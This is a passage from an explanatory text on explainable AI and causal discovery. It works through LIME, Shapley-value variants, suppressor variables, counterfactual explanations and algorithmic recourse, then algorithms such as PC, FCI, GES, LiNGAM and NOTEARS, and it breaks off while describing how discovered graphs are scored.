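LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to these outputs, such as a weighted sum. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂ and the case is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. Close to this case the output is roughly x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, so x₂ gets three times the weight of x₁. For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, x₁ gets three times the weight of x₂. The weights describe how the output responds to small changes around one particular case.

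With images, the software alters patches of the picture. In *A Comparison of Causal Discovery and Explainable AI (XAI) for Image Datasets*, Rawal, Raglin and colleagues trained a network to tell tigers from zebras, and LIME highlighted the head, pattern, colour and fur. They also applied a causal discovery program to a table of the animals' attributes, and it listed eleven direct causes of the classification, including diet and habitat. They consider it a limitation that LIME cannot highlight an animal's diet. But the network receives only pixels, so an explanation of the network should leave diet out.

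### Shapley values: dividing the output into shares

SHAP is a widely used program for feature attribution, which means dividing a model's output into shares credited to its inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the features of a case become known one at a time. Let v(S) be the output one would expect if only the features in the set S were known. A feature's credit is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all n! orders of the n features:

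φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where B contains the features that come before i in a given order. The credits add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output.

A model needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide how to fill in the unknown ones. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. Both inputs are standard normal (bell-shaped, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is (1, 1), so the two inputs' credits must add up to 1.

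One option is conditioning, which fills in the unknown input from cases where the known input has the same value. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8. If x₂ becomes known first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.8, and x₁ then adds the remaining 0.2. If x₁ becomes known first, it gets the full 1 and x₂ gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 0.4, although the model never uses x₂.

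Another option is to draw the unknown input from the whole population, independently of the known input. The average of x₁ is then 0 whatever x₂ is, so x₂ adds nothing in either order. The credit is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third option, which is to set the known input by an intervention and work out how the unknown one responds. If x₂ causes x₁, then do(x₂ = 1) raises the average of x₁ to 0.8, so x₁ gets a credit of 0.6 and x₂ gets 0.4. If x₁ causes x₂, or a confounder causes both, the intervention leaves the average of x₁ at 0, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

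In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) fill in missing features by conditioning, but use causal knowledge to count only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. The table gives the credits for x₁ and x₂ under all four methods.

| Method | x₂ causes x₁ | x₁ causes x₂ | A confounder causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
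| Independent filling-in | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The data are identical in all three columns, so no analysis of the data and the model could show which column applies. A causal attribution also requires at least part of the causal graph. The method of Heskes and colleagues can work with a partial order of the features, plus a judgement about whether features at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause.

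### The dispute over the right version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent filling-in. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers someone enters into the program. The entries cause the output, regardless of how the features are related in the world. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, so intervening on the program's inputs is the same as filling in the rest independently. In the example above, x₂ should get no credit because changing it never changes the output.

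According to Janzing and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning, but found this hard to compute and used independent filling-in as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve on it.

Frye and colleagues object that filling in features independently can produce impossible people, such as someone in their census data who is both "never married" and a "husband". This does no harm if the model is f = x₁. But a neural network trained without examples of unmarried husbands may give arbitrary outputs for them, and the credits then depend partly on those outputs.

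Their other objection concerns causes that work through other features. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest asymmetric Shapley value when they placed sex, age, race and native country before features like occupation and marital status. A company that only checks how strongly its program responds to the entry for sex could miss this influence.

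Heskes and colleagues agree that explanations should credit indirect causes. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 when it was about 13°C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. Independent filling-in attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, while causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature.

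They also criticise the asymmetric method as unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coins shows heads, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each coin gets a credit of 1/4. If an analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the asymmetric credits change to 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second, even if the first coin has no effect on the second.

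Much of this dispute disappears once we specify what we want to know. Independent filling-in is right for finding which inputs a program responds to. Conditioning shows what a feature reveals about the output, including through other features. Causal Shapley values come closest to showing how the output would change if something changed the feature in the world. The output is still a prediction, though, so a feature that raises the predicted risk of a disease may not cause the disease.

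### Suppressor variables

SHAP's results often resemble a simple description of the data. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2025), in *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?*, ranked features by how much their averages differ between people with and without an outcome, then compared this ranking with one based on SHAP values for a neural network. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.95 for a diabetes dataset and 0.61 for a dataset of Titanic passengers. Salgado and colleagues point out that their ranking is descriptive and may put confounded features near the top, so its agreement with SHAP is not evidence of causation.

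A feature can also get credit when its average does not differ between the groups at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, although the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their example,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast. This amount is independent of whether the patient has diabetes. With their figures for the noise and for how common diabetes is (15%), the best possible predictive model is approximately

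log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7.

For a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is 96% if the carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 20, but 3% if it was 60. A big breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is less likely. Shapley values based on conditioning therefore give a big breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable here, a feature that improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In the causal graph, breakfast and diabetes both have arrows pointing to glucose, which makes glucose a collider. Two independent causes of a collider become correlated among cases with the same value of the collider, as allergy and lung cancer do among patients who cough.

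Causal Shapley values still give breakfast negative credit. If the software sets breakfast first, glucose rises with it and the two effects on the output roughly cancel. But if it sets glucose first, a bigger breakfast still lowers the output, so the average over both orders is negative.

Martin and Haufe propose intervening to set the other features and just observing the one whose credit they are computing. An intervention on glucose removes the arrows into it, so breakfast and diabetes stay independent and breakfast gets no credit. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values mostly gave it negative credit, while the new method gave it positive credit.

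This method needs the causal graph and assumes that there are no hidden confounders. It is also slow because it requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. It gives a high glucose reading positive credit, although glucose is an effect of diabetes in this example. The credits measure how informative a feature is, so they do not show what would prevent the disease.

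Considering each feature on its own would also avoid the problem with breakfast. But it would miss features that predict the output only in combination, like the two coins.

### "Raise your income and you will get the loan"

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest telling people what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000. To find this, the software looks for the smallest change to the input that leads to a different decision, while keeping all other variables constant. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future. The bank does not have to reveal how its program works or know which variables cause which.

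Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) note in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that counterfactual explanations are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. A causal counterfactual recomputes everything that depends on the changed variable, while a counterfactual explanation leaves the other inputs alone. For example, an explanation of a program with the Pittsburgh asthma rule might correctly state that the program would have classed a patient as low-risk if she had had asthma. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe only what the system "believes", which may not be true of the world.

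The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with two inputs. A bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × account balance ≥ $225,000.

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in her account, so she is $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that

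balance = 0.3 × salary + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects the balance. Her own figures give u = $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance rises to $28,000, and she reaches exactly $225,000. She needs a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000.

The advice can also leave an applicant further from getting the loan. Suppose another bank requires salary − 2 × annual rent to be at least $30,000, and an applicant earns $40,000 and pays $10,000 in rent. If her rent stayed the same, a salary of $50,000 would be enough. But if she earns that salary and spends 60 cents of every additional dollar on a better flat, her rent rises to $16,000 and her score falls from $20,000 to $18,000.

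Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the features a person changes have no effect on the other inputs. In their loan example, the balance meets this condition but the salary doesn't, because a higher salary lets a person save more. To follow the advice about salary exactly, she would have to keep her balance at $25,000 by spending or giving away what she would otherwise have saved.

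They propose causal recourse, which searches for the set of interventions that changes the decision with the least effort. This requires a structural causal model, and if the model is wrong, the advice can be wrong too. If the applicant in the first example saves 10% of her salary instead of 30%, a raise to $85,000 increases her balance by only $1,000. Her score is then $215,000, and the bank rejects her again. The search also needs a measure of how hard each action is, and the difficulty of getting a raise or saving $5,000 differs from person to person.

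Even correct advice is only about the bank's decision. An applicant could borrow $5,000 from a friend and put it in her account. This would get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models simple enough to read. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader may not know which. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that simple approximations tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, where people have most reason to want an explanation.

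Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues supports this, because it slightly outperformed the models they compared it with. Her argument is weaker for images, because a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is not readable in any useful sense.

A readable model can still mislead people about causes. The best model for the breakfast example is a formula with three numbers. It is easy to read, but it gives a negative weight to a feature that has nothing to do with diabetes. Martin and Haufe cite earlier work which found that suppressor variables get weight in linear models and in additive models, the kind that Caruana and colleagues used.

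Reading the model at least lets experts notice a suspicious weight, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If the feature were a newly discovered protein, a negative weight could mean that the protein protects patients, that doctors treat patients with high levels more aggressively, or that the feature is a suppressor. Deleting the weight can make some predictions worse. Without the carbohydrate intake, the best prediction for anyone with a glucose reading of 125 is 7%, which is far too low for the patient whose true probability is 96%.

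### Is it enough to explain the model?

Afroogh, Haufe, Karimi and colleagues argue that explaining black boxes after the fact has largely failed. They cite evidence that explanations of language models' answers make people rely more on those answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Other studies they cite found that explanations can hide a model's bias, or make the model seem to use race when it uses a correlated feature such as age.

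They also cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations therefore failed to protect the clinicians from the bias, although such protection is one of the main reasons for providing them. We can't tell from this figure whether the explanations did any damage, since it includes the effect of the biased predictions.

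Afroogh and colleagues would prefer experts to test and certify AI systems, much as doctors rely on paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although its mechanism is not fully understood. But a drug trial gives the drug to some people and not to others, so it measures the effect of taking it. Checking a model's predictions against hospital records does not measure the effect of acting on them, and the asthma rule would have passed such a check. Cooper and colleagues' proposal to give the model to randomly chosen doctors is closer to a drug trial.

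Part of their case is that explanations in a scientific field should be about real-world phenomena. But a program is also part of the world, and people have good reasons to ask how it works. It is also unusually easy to study causally, because researchers can change one input, leave the rest alone, and repeat this as often as they like. This is how DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that their networks responded to the side markers on chest X-rays. They didn't need a causal graph of COVID-19, although they needed some medical knowledge to recognise the response as a fault. An applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs to know what the bank's program responded to, especially if it responded to the wrong things.

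Afroogh and colleagues accept this kind of analysis as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the world, and they report that explanation methods have mostly helped developers find faults in their models. Within the same limit, a bank can tell an applicant that its program would have accepted her with a salary of $100,000 and all other entries unchanged. The bank would also have to know how a raise would affect her savings and rent before it could promise her the loan if she gets one.

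## How can causes be discovered from data?

Causal Shapley values and causal recourse both require at least part of a causal graph, and neither includes a way to find one. Experts can draw the graph, but they may disagree, or the subject may be too new for them to know much. Causal discovery instead infers the graph from data. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data alone are not enough to do this, so every method adds assumptions. These assumptions determine how much of the graph a method can recover and when it will get the graph wrong.

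### What independences reveal

In the earlier sleep example, three causal models fitted the same data about poor sleep and depression. A third variable can help distinguish such models. Suppose researchers also record who works night shifts and find that half of the population does (the figures are invented). Of the night workers, 80% sleep badly, compared with 20% of day workers. As before, 80% of bad sleepers and 20% of good sleepers are depressed. Depression is more common among night workers (68%) than day workers (32%), but among bad sleepers the share is 80% on either shift. Shift and depression are conditionally independent given sleep, which means that if we already know how a person sleeps, knowing their shift doesn't help us predict whether they are depressed.

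Three graphs imply this independence:

- **Chain:** night shifts → poor sleep → depression.
- **Reversed chain:** depression → poor sleep → night shifts, for example because people who can't sleep anyway take night work.
- **Fork:** night shifts ← poor sleep → depression.

With suitable percentages, all three produce exactly the same data. For example, in each of them, 32% of people work nights, sleep badly and are depressed.

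The collider, night shifts → poor sleep ← depression, implies that night shifts and depression are independent in the whole population but dependent among people who sleep badly, just as allergy and lung cancer are dependent among patients who cough. Researchers who see this pattern can reject the other three graphs.

A rule called d-separation extends this to larger graphs. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a set of variables S blocks a path in either of two cases:

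- S contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there.
- The path has a collider, and S contains neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects.

If a set of variables S blocks every path between two other variables, those two are independent given S. This holds in every acyclic structural causal model with independent noise terms.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, so tests of independence cannot distinguish between them. Verma and Pearl showed in 1991 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. A chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to a class of 50 graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting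 point. If an arrow joins every pair of ten variables, the class has 3,628,800 members.

Inferring a class from data usually requires two further assumptions. Faithfulness, as before, rules out independences that arise because effects cancel. Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. A cause that affects only one measured variable can be missing, because it counts as noise.

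### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its developers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class by testing independences. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) demonstrates it on the graph A → C ← B, C → D. As an illustration, A could be an allergy, B lung cancer, C coughing and D buying cough syrup. The algorithm receives only the data, and in this example every test result is correct.

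1. **Connect everything.** The program starts with an undirected edge between every pair: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D.
2. **Test each pair on its own.** Allergy and lung cancer are independent, so the program removes A–B. All other pairs are dependent.
3. **Test the connected pairs given one other variable.** Allergy affects syrup purchases only through coughing, so A and D are independent given C. The same is true of B and D. The program removes A–D and B–D.
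4. **Test given larger sets.** The three remaining edges, A–C, B–C and C–D, survive every further test.
5. **Find the colliders.** A and B both connect to C but not to each other, and they were independent without conditioning on C. In a chain or fork through C they would have been dependent, so the arrows must be A → C ← B.
6. **Direct the remaining edges.** If D caused C, then C would be a collider between A and D, and A and D would have been independent in step 2. They were dependent, so the arrow is C → D.

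Here the class has only one member, so the program recovers the whole graph. In the night-shift chain, it would leave both edges undirected. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* explains that an analyst can then use outside knowledge, such as theory or the order of events, to forbid or require certain arrows. If the researchers know that people's sleep got worse because they started night work, the first arrow is night shifts → poor sleep. The other must then be poor sleep → depression, since the opposite direction would create a collider.

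When some edges stay undirected, an analyst can estimate an effect in every graph of the class. The effect of bad sleep on depression, compared with good sleep, is 60 percentage points in the chain and the fork, and zero in the reversed chain. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that ranked genes in thale cress, a small plant, by their smallest effect on flowering time in any graph of the class. Researchers then tested nine highly ranked genes that were not known to influence flowering, and found that four did.

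PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if each has few connections, but its results are only as reliable as its independence tests. A test cannot prove independence, so PC treats two variables as independent unless the evidence of dependence passes a threshold that the analyst sets. Conditioning also splits the data into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 groups, so 1,000 records leave fewer than one record per group on average.

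A single wrong test result can affect several arrows. If allergy and lung cancer looked correlated in the sample, the program would keep the edge A–B. The collider rule requires two unconnected causes, so it would no longer apply to A and B, and the last step would have no arrow to start from. The output would contain one false edge and no arrows.

### When effects cancel

Some errors persist even with unlimited data. Consider three variables with independent, normally distributed noise terms, each with a variance of 1:

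X₁ = N₁

X₂ = X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

For example, X₁ could be how ill a patient is, X₂ the dose of a drug, and X₃ the patient's symptoms a week later, all measured relative to the average. Sicker patients get a higher dose, and each additional unit of the drug reduces the symptoms by one unit. Inserting the first two equations into the third gives X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. The covariance of dose and symptoms is therefore

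Cov(X₂, X₃) = Var(N₁) − Var(N₂) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Variables that are jointly normal and uncorrelated are independent. A drug can work even when the data show no relation between dose and symptoms, for example because patients on high doses were sicker to begin with.

PC would remove the edge between dose and symptoms. Because both are still connected to illness, and are independent without conditioning on illness, it would conclude that dose → illness ← symptoms. This graph omits the drug's effect and has both arrows backwards. More data would only confirm the graph, because it implies exactly the independences that hold.

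*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) uses the same equations with noise that is not normally distributed. Dose and symptoms are then still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so faithfulness holds. A program that tests only for correlation would make the same mistake, but a more general test could detect the dependence.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero, in the same sense as the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem. But some systems exist to cancel out effects. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so the indoor temperature can be nearly independent of the outdoor temperature, even though the outdoor temperature affects it.

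Near-cancellation is also a problem when data are limited. If the coefficient of X₁ in the third equation were 2.1 instead of 2, the correlation between dose and symptoms would be about 0.04. A standard test at the 5% level with 1,000 patients would miss it about three times out of four.

One response is to assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence the graph implies to exceed some minimum strength. Kugler and colleagues cite work by Uhler and others showing that violations of this assumption are not negligible and quickly become more common as graphs get larger and denser. They also cite a proof that faithfulness alone can't guarantee any particular accuracy at any fixed sample size.

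Knowing the order of events can make the faithfulness assumption unnecessary. Suppose an analyst knows that illness comes before the dose and the dose comes before the later symptoms. The analyst can then predict the later symptoms from illness and dose. If there are no hidden common causes, the weight on the dose will be close to −1, its true effect.

### Hidden causes

PC can also go wrong if a common cause is missing from the data. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, does not assume causal sufficiency and can sometimes show that a hidden cause exists.

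In the earlier model where unrecorded chronic pain causes both poor sleep and depression, suppose researchers also record night shifts, which affect only sleep, and bereavement, which affects only depression:

night shifts → poor sleep ← (pain) → depression ← bereavement

Night shifts and depression are independent, although both are correlated with poor sleep. By the collider rule, the edge between sleep and depression must have an arrowhead at sleep, so poor sleep does not cause depression. Bereavement and poor sleep are likewise independent, although both are correlated with depression, so the edge also has an arrowhead at depression, and depression does not cause poor sleep. Since poor sleep and depression remain correlated whatever else the researchers condition on, they must share a hidden cause. FCI draws this as poor sleep ↔ depression, which it could not have inferred from any amount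 of data on sleep and depression alone.

FCI leaves open why night shifts and poor sleep are correlated. The shifts may disturb sleep, the two may have a hidden common cause, or both may be true. FCI marks the undecided end of the edge with a circle. Its output is called a partial ancestral graph.

FCI can sometimes rule out a hidden cause. In the cough syrup example, suppose that something unrecorded made people both cough and buy syrup. Coughing would then be a collider between allergy and this hidden cause, so conditioning on coughing would make allergy and syrup purchases dependent. But the two are independent given coughing, so no such hidden cause exists.

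These conclusions still rely on faithfulness and correct tests. In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) chose FCI because they could not rule out hidden causes in their data. They treat the resulting graphs as hypotheses.

### Scoring whole graphs

Another approach is to give each graph a score for how well it fits the data and look for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion,

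score = log-likelihood − (k/2) × log n,

where the log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and n is the number of records. An extra arrow never makes the best fit worse, so without the penalty a graph that connects everything would always score at least as well as any other. With 1,000 records, log n is about 6.9. An arrow that adds one number to the model must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5 to be worth including.

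Scoring every possible graph quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Three variables have 25 possible graphs, but ten have about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer more than 130,000 years to score at a million graphs per second. Exact methods that avoid scoring each graph separately are still feasible only up to about 30 variables, according to Kugler and colleagues.

Greedy equivalence search (GES) searches only a small part of this space. It starts without any arrows and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. When no addition improves the score, it removes arrows in the same way until no removal does either. It moves between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs, because graphs in the same class usually get the same score. Glymour and colleagues report that GES and PC arrive at the same class with unlimited data, under nearly the same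 assumptions.

With limited data, GES may stop at a graph that no single change would improve, even though a very different graph would score higher. Some newer programs search over orderings of the variables instead. In each ordering, causes must come before their effects, so the program only has to choose each variable's causes from the variables before it. Ten variables have about 3.6 million possible orderings, far fewer than the number of possible graphs. Kugler and colleagues report that two such programs, BOSS and FLOP, perform substantially better than GES.

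GES assumes causal sufficiency, so it will draw an arrow between sleep and depression to represent their correlation if pain is missing from the data. GFCI, which combines GES and FCI, allows for hidden causes.

### Asymmetries in the noise

With only two variables, a test can show whether they are dependent, but not which one is the cause. Other methods infer the direction from the noise, which should be independent of the cause but is often not independent of the effect.

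For example, let X be the number on a red die, N the number on a white die, and Y = X + N their total, so that X is a cause of Y. Whatever the red die shows, the remainder Y − X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. The backward model treats Y as the cause of X, and its best linear prediction of X is Y/2. If the total is 12, the red die must show 6, so the prediction is right. If the total is 7, the red die could show anything from 1 to 6, so the prediction can be wrong by up to 2.5. The size of the error depends on the total, which shows that the backward model is wrong.

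The method fails if X and N are normally distributed, or Gaussian, as statisticians also call it. Say both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best prediction of X is again Y/2, and its error is (X − N)/2, which is uncorrelated with Y. For normal variables this means that it is independent of Y. The error has a variance of 1/2 whatever the value of Y, so

X = Y/2 + independent noise

describes the data as well as the true model does. A plot of the data is an oval cloud of points, and after rescaling both variables to the same spread, it looks the same with the axes swapped. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, give the general result: a linear relation with independent noise can be reversed only if the cause and the noise are both normal.

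LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) uses this for any number of variables. One version looks for a variable that can be used to predict each of the others with errors that are independent of it. This variable has no causes among the rest. The program subtracts its influence from the others and repeats the search until all the variables are in causal order. LiNGAM returns a single graph instead of a class of graphs, and estimates the strength of each effect. It does not need faithfulness, so it could find the effect of the drug in the drug example if the noise were not normal.

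Researchers disagree about whether real noise is far enough from normal for LiNGAM. Glymour and colleagues point out that a sum of independent parts is exactly normal only if every part is normal, so exactly normal variables should be rare in linear systems. But sums of many small influences tend to be close to normal, and the closer they are, the more data LiNGAM needs.

Additive noise models, Y = f(X) + N, also allow curved relations. The causal direction is then usually identifiable, even with normal noise. For example, if Y = X² + N and the noise is small, a Y of 9 means X is close to either 3 or −3, while a Y of 0 means X is close to 0. X therefore can't be described as a function of Y plus noise that has the same distribution for every Y. Peters and colleagues prove that exceptions are rare, and that if the cause and the noise are both normal, the only exception is a straight line.

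These methods require the noise to enter in the way they assume. If noise multiplies the effect of the cause instead of adding to it, an additive model is wrong in both directions. Taking logarithms can solve this, since log(X × N) = log X + log N, but the analyst has to know to do it. If any function and any kind of noise were allowed, a model with independent noise would exist in both directions, and the asymmetry would disappear. The methods also work poorly for variables with few possible values, such as whether someone is depressed.

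### Turning the search into calculus

Zheng and colleagues replaced the search through separate graphs with the kind of gradual optimisation that developers use to train neural networks. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, represent a graph on d variables by a table of numbers W, in which wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. Their method, NOTEARS, minimises

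(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|.

Here X is the table of data and n the number of records. The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its causes, and the second pushes weak arrows towards zero, more strongly if λ is larger. Without a further condition, the program could use two variables to predict each other. NOTEARS therefore requires

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where W∘W is the table of squared strengths and tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The exponential of a table M is I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, in which I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal of Mᵏ is positive exactly where k arrows lead from a variable back to itself. Squaring the strengths first makes sure that positive and negative cycles cannot cancel. Since the diagonal of I adds up to d, h(W) is zero only if the graph has no cycles.

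For two variables with an arrow of strength a in one direction and b in the other, the formula becomes

h = a²b² + a⁴b⁴/12 + …,

which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because h changes smoothly, a standard program can reduce it step by step, and Zheng and colleagues needed only about 50 lines of code. Later methods use conditions that are faster to compute or easier to optimise. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) describes two of them, a polynomial and one based on the logarithm of a determinant.

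*Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) points out that this method avoids searching a huge number of separate graphs, but may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Zheng and colleagues found that their results scored close to the best possible, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

A graph without cycles also need not be causal. Suppose X has a variance of 1 and Y = X + N, where the noise N also has a variance of 1. If the arrow runs from X to Y, the unexplained variances are 1 for X and 1 for Y, or 2 in total. If it runs from Y to X, they are 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, or 2.5 in total. If we ignore the penalty on arrows, the squared error is lower for the correct direction. But measuring X in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100. The totals become 101 for the correct direction and 52 for the wrong one, so changing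 the units reverses the arrow.

The choice between these two graphs therefore depends on the relative sizes of the noise terms. Kugler and colleagues note that in simulated test data, effects often have larger variances than their causes, which could explain why NOTEARS does better on such data than theory predicts.

### What experiments add

An experiment can distinguish graphs that observational data cannot. In the night-shift example, one trial that improves people's sleep is enough to tell the three equivalent graphs apart. If the chain is correct, fewer people will be depressed but just as many will work nights. If the reversed chain is correct, only the number of night workers will change. If the fork is correct, both numbers will change.

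But a trial shows only the effects of the variable that researchers randomise. If a randomised variable V is unrelated to W, either W causes V or the two have no direct connection. Researchers need another experiment or observational data to find out which.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to identify any graph on N variables. If researchers can randomise only one variable per experiment, they need N − 1 in the worst case, for N greater than 2. If they can randomise any number at once, each independently, they need

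⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 10 variables this is 4 experiments instead of 9, and for 100 variables it is 7 instead of 99. The count includes passive observation as an experiment in which nobody randomises anything.

The smaller number is possible because one experiment can test many pairs. For example, eight variables can be labelled with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises all variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one of them and tests for an arrow from it to the other. But the variable 111 is randomised every time, so these experiments can't show what causes it. That requires observational data, which count as a fourth experiment in which nothing is randomised.

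Researchers need more experiments when they can randomise only a limited number of variables at once. With 16 variables, the worst case is 5 experiments without a limit, 7 if they can randomise at most four variables per experiment, and 15 if they can randomise only one. The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables has an arrow between them and the researchers choose their experiments in an unlucky order. Most graphs need fewer experiments, and prior knowledge can reduce the number further.

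These figures assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and enough data to identify every independence correctly. With hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N on several at once, would be enough. In practice, the main obstacle is often that researchers cannot randomise a variable at all. Biologists can switch off several genes at once, but nobody can assign people to have asthma. Natural differences between environments can sometimes replace experiments, as in invariant causal prediction.

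### The methods compared

All the methods below, in their standard forms, assume that the graph has no cycles.

| Method | Other main assumptions | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness, causal sufficiency | Markov equivalence class | One wrong test changes several arrows |
| FCI | Faithfulness | Partial ancestral graph, which can show hidden causes | Many edges remain undecided |
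| GES | Faithfulness, causal sufficiency, a suitable score | Markov equivalence class | Search stops before the best graph |
| LiNGAM | Linear effects, noise that is not normal, causal sufficiency | One graph with effect sizes | Noise is too close to normal |
| Additive noise models | Noise that adds to the effect of the causes, causal sufficiency | Usually one graph | Noise depends on the cause |
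| NOTEARS | Linear effects, noise terms on comparable scales, causal sufficiency | One graph with effect sizes | A change of units reverses arrows |
| Experiments (Eberhardt and colleagues) | Variables that researchers can randomise, faithfulness, causal sufficiency | One graph | Trials are impossible, unethical or too expensive |

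## How well does causal discovery work?

To test a discovery method, researchers need data from a system whose causal graph they already know. They give the method only the data and compare the graph it produces with the true one. Most tests use simulated data, which a program generates from a random graph. Real systems with a known graph are rare. Researchers can get the graph from physics or engineering in a few cases, such as river networks and industrial processes, but otherwise they mostly have to rely on experts.

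### Scoring a graph

In the cough syrup example, allergy and lung cancer cause coughing, and coughing leads people to buy syrup, so the true graph has three arrows. Suppose a method finds allergy → coughing and coughing → syrup, reverses the arrow between lung cancer and coughing, and adds a false arrow from allergy to syrup.

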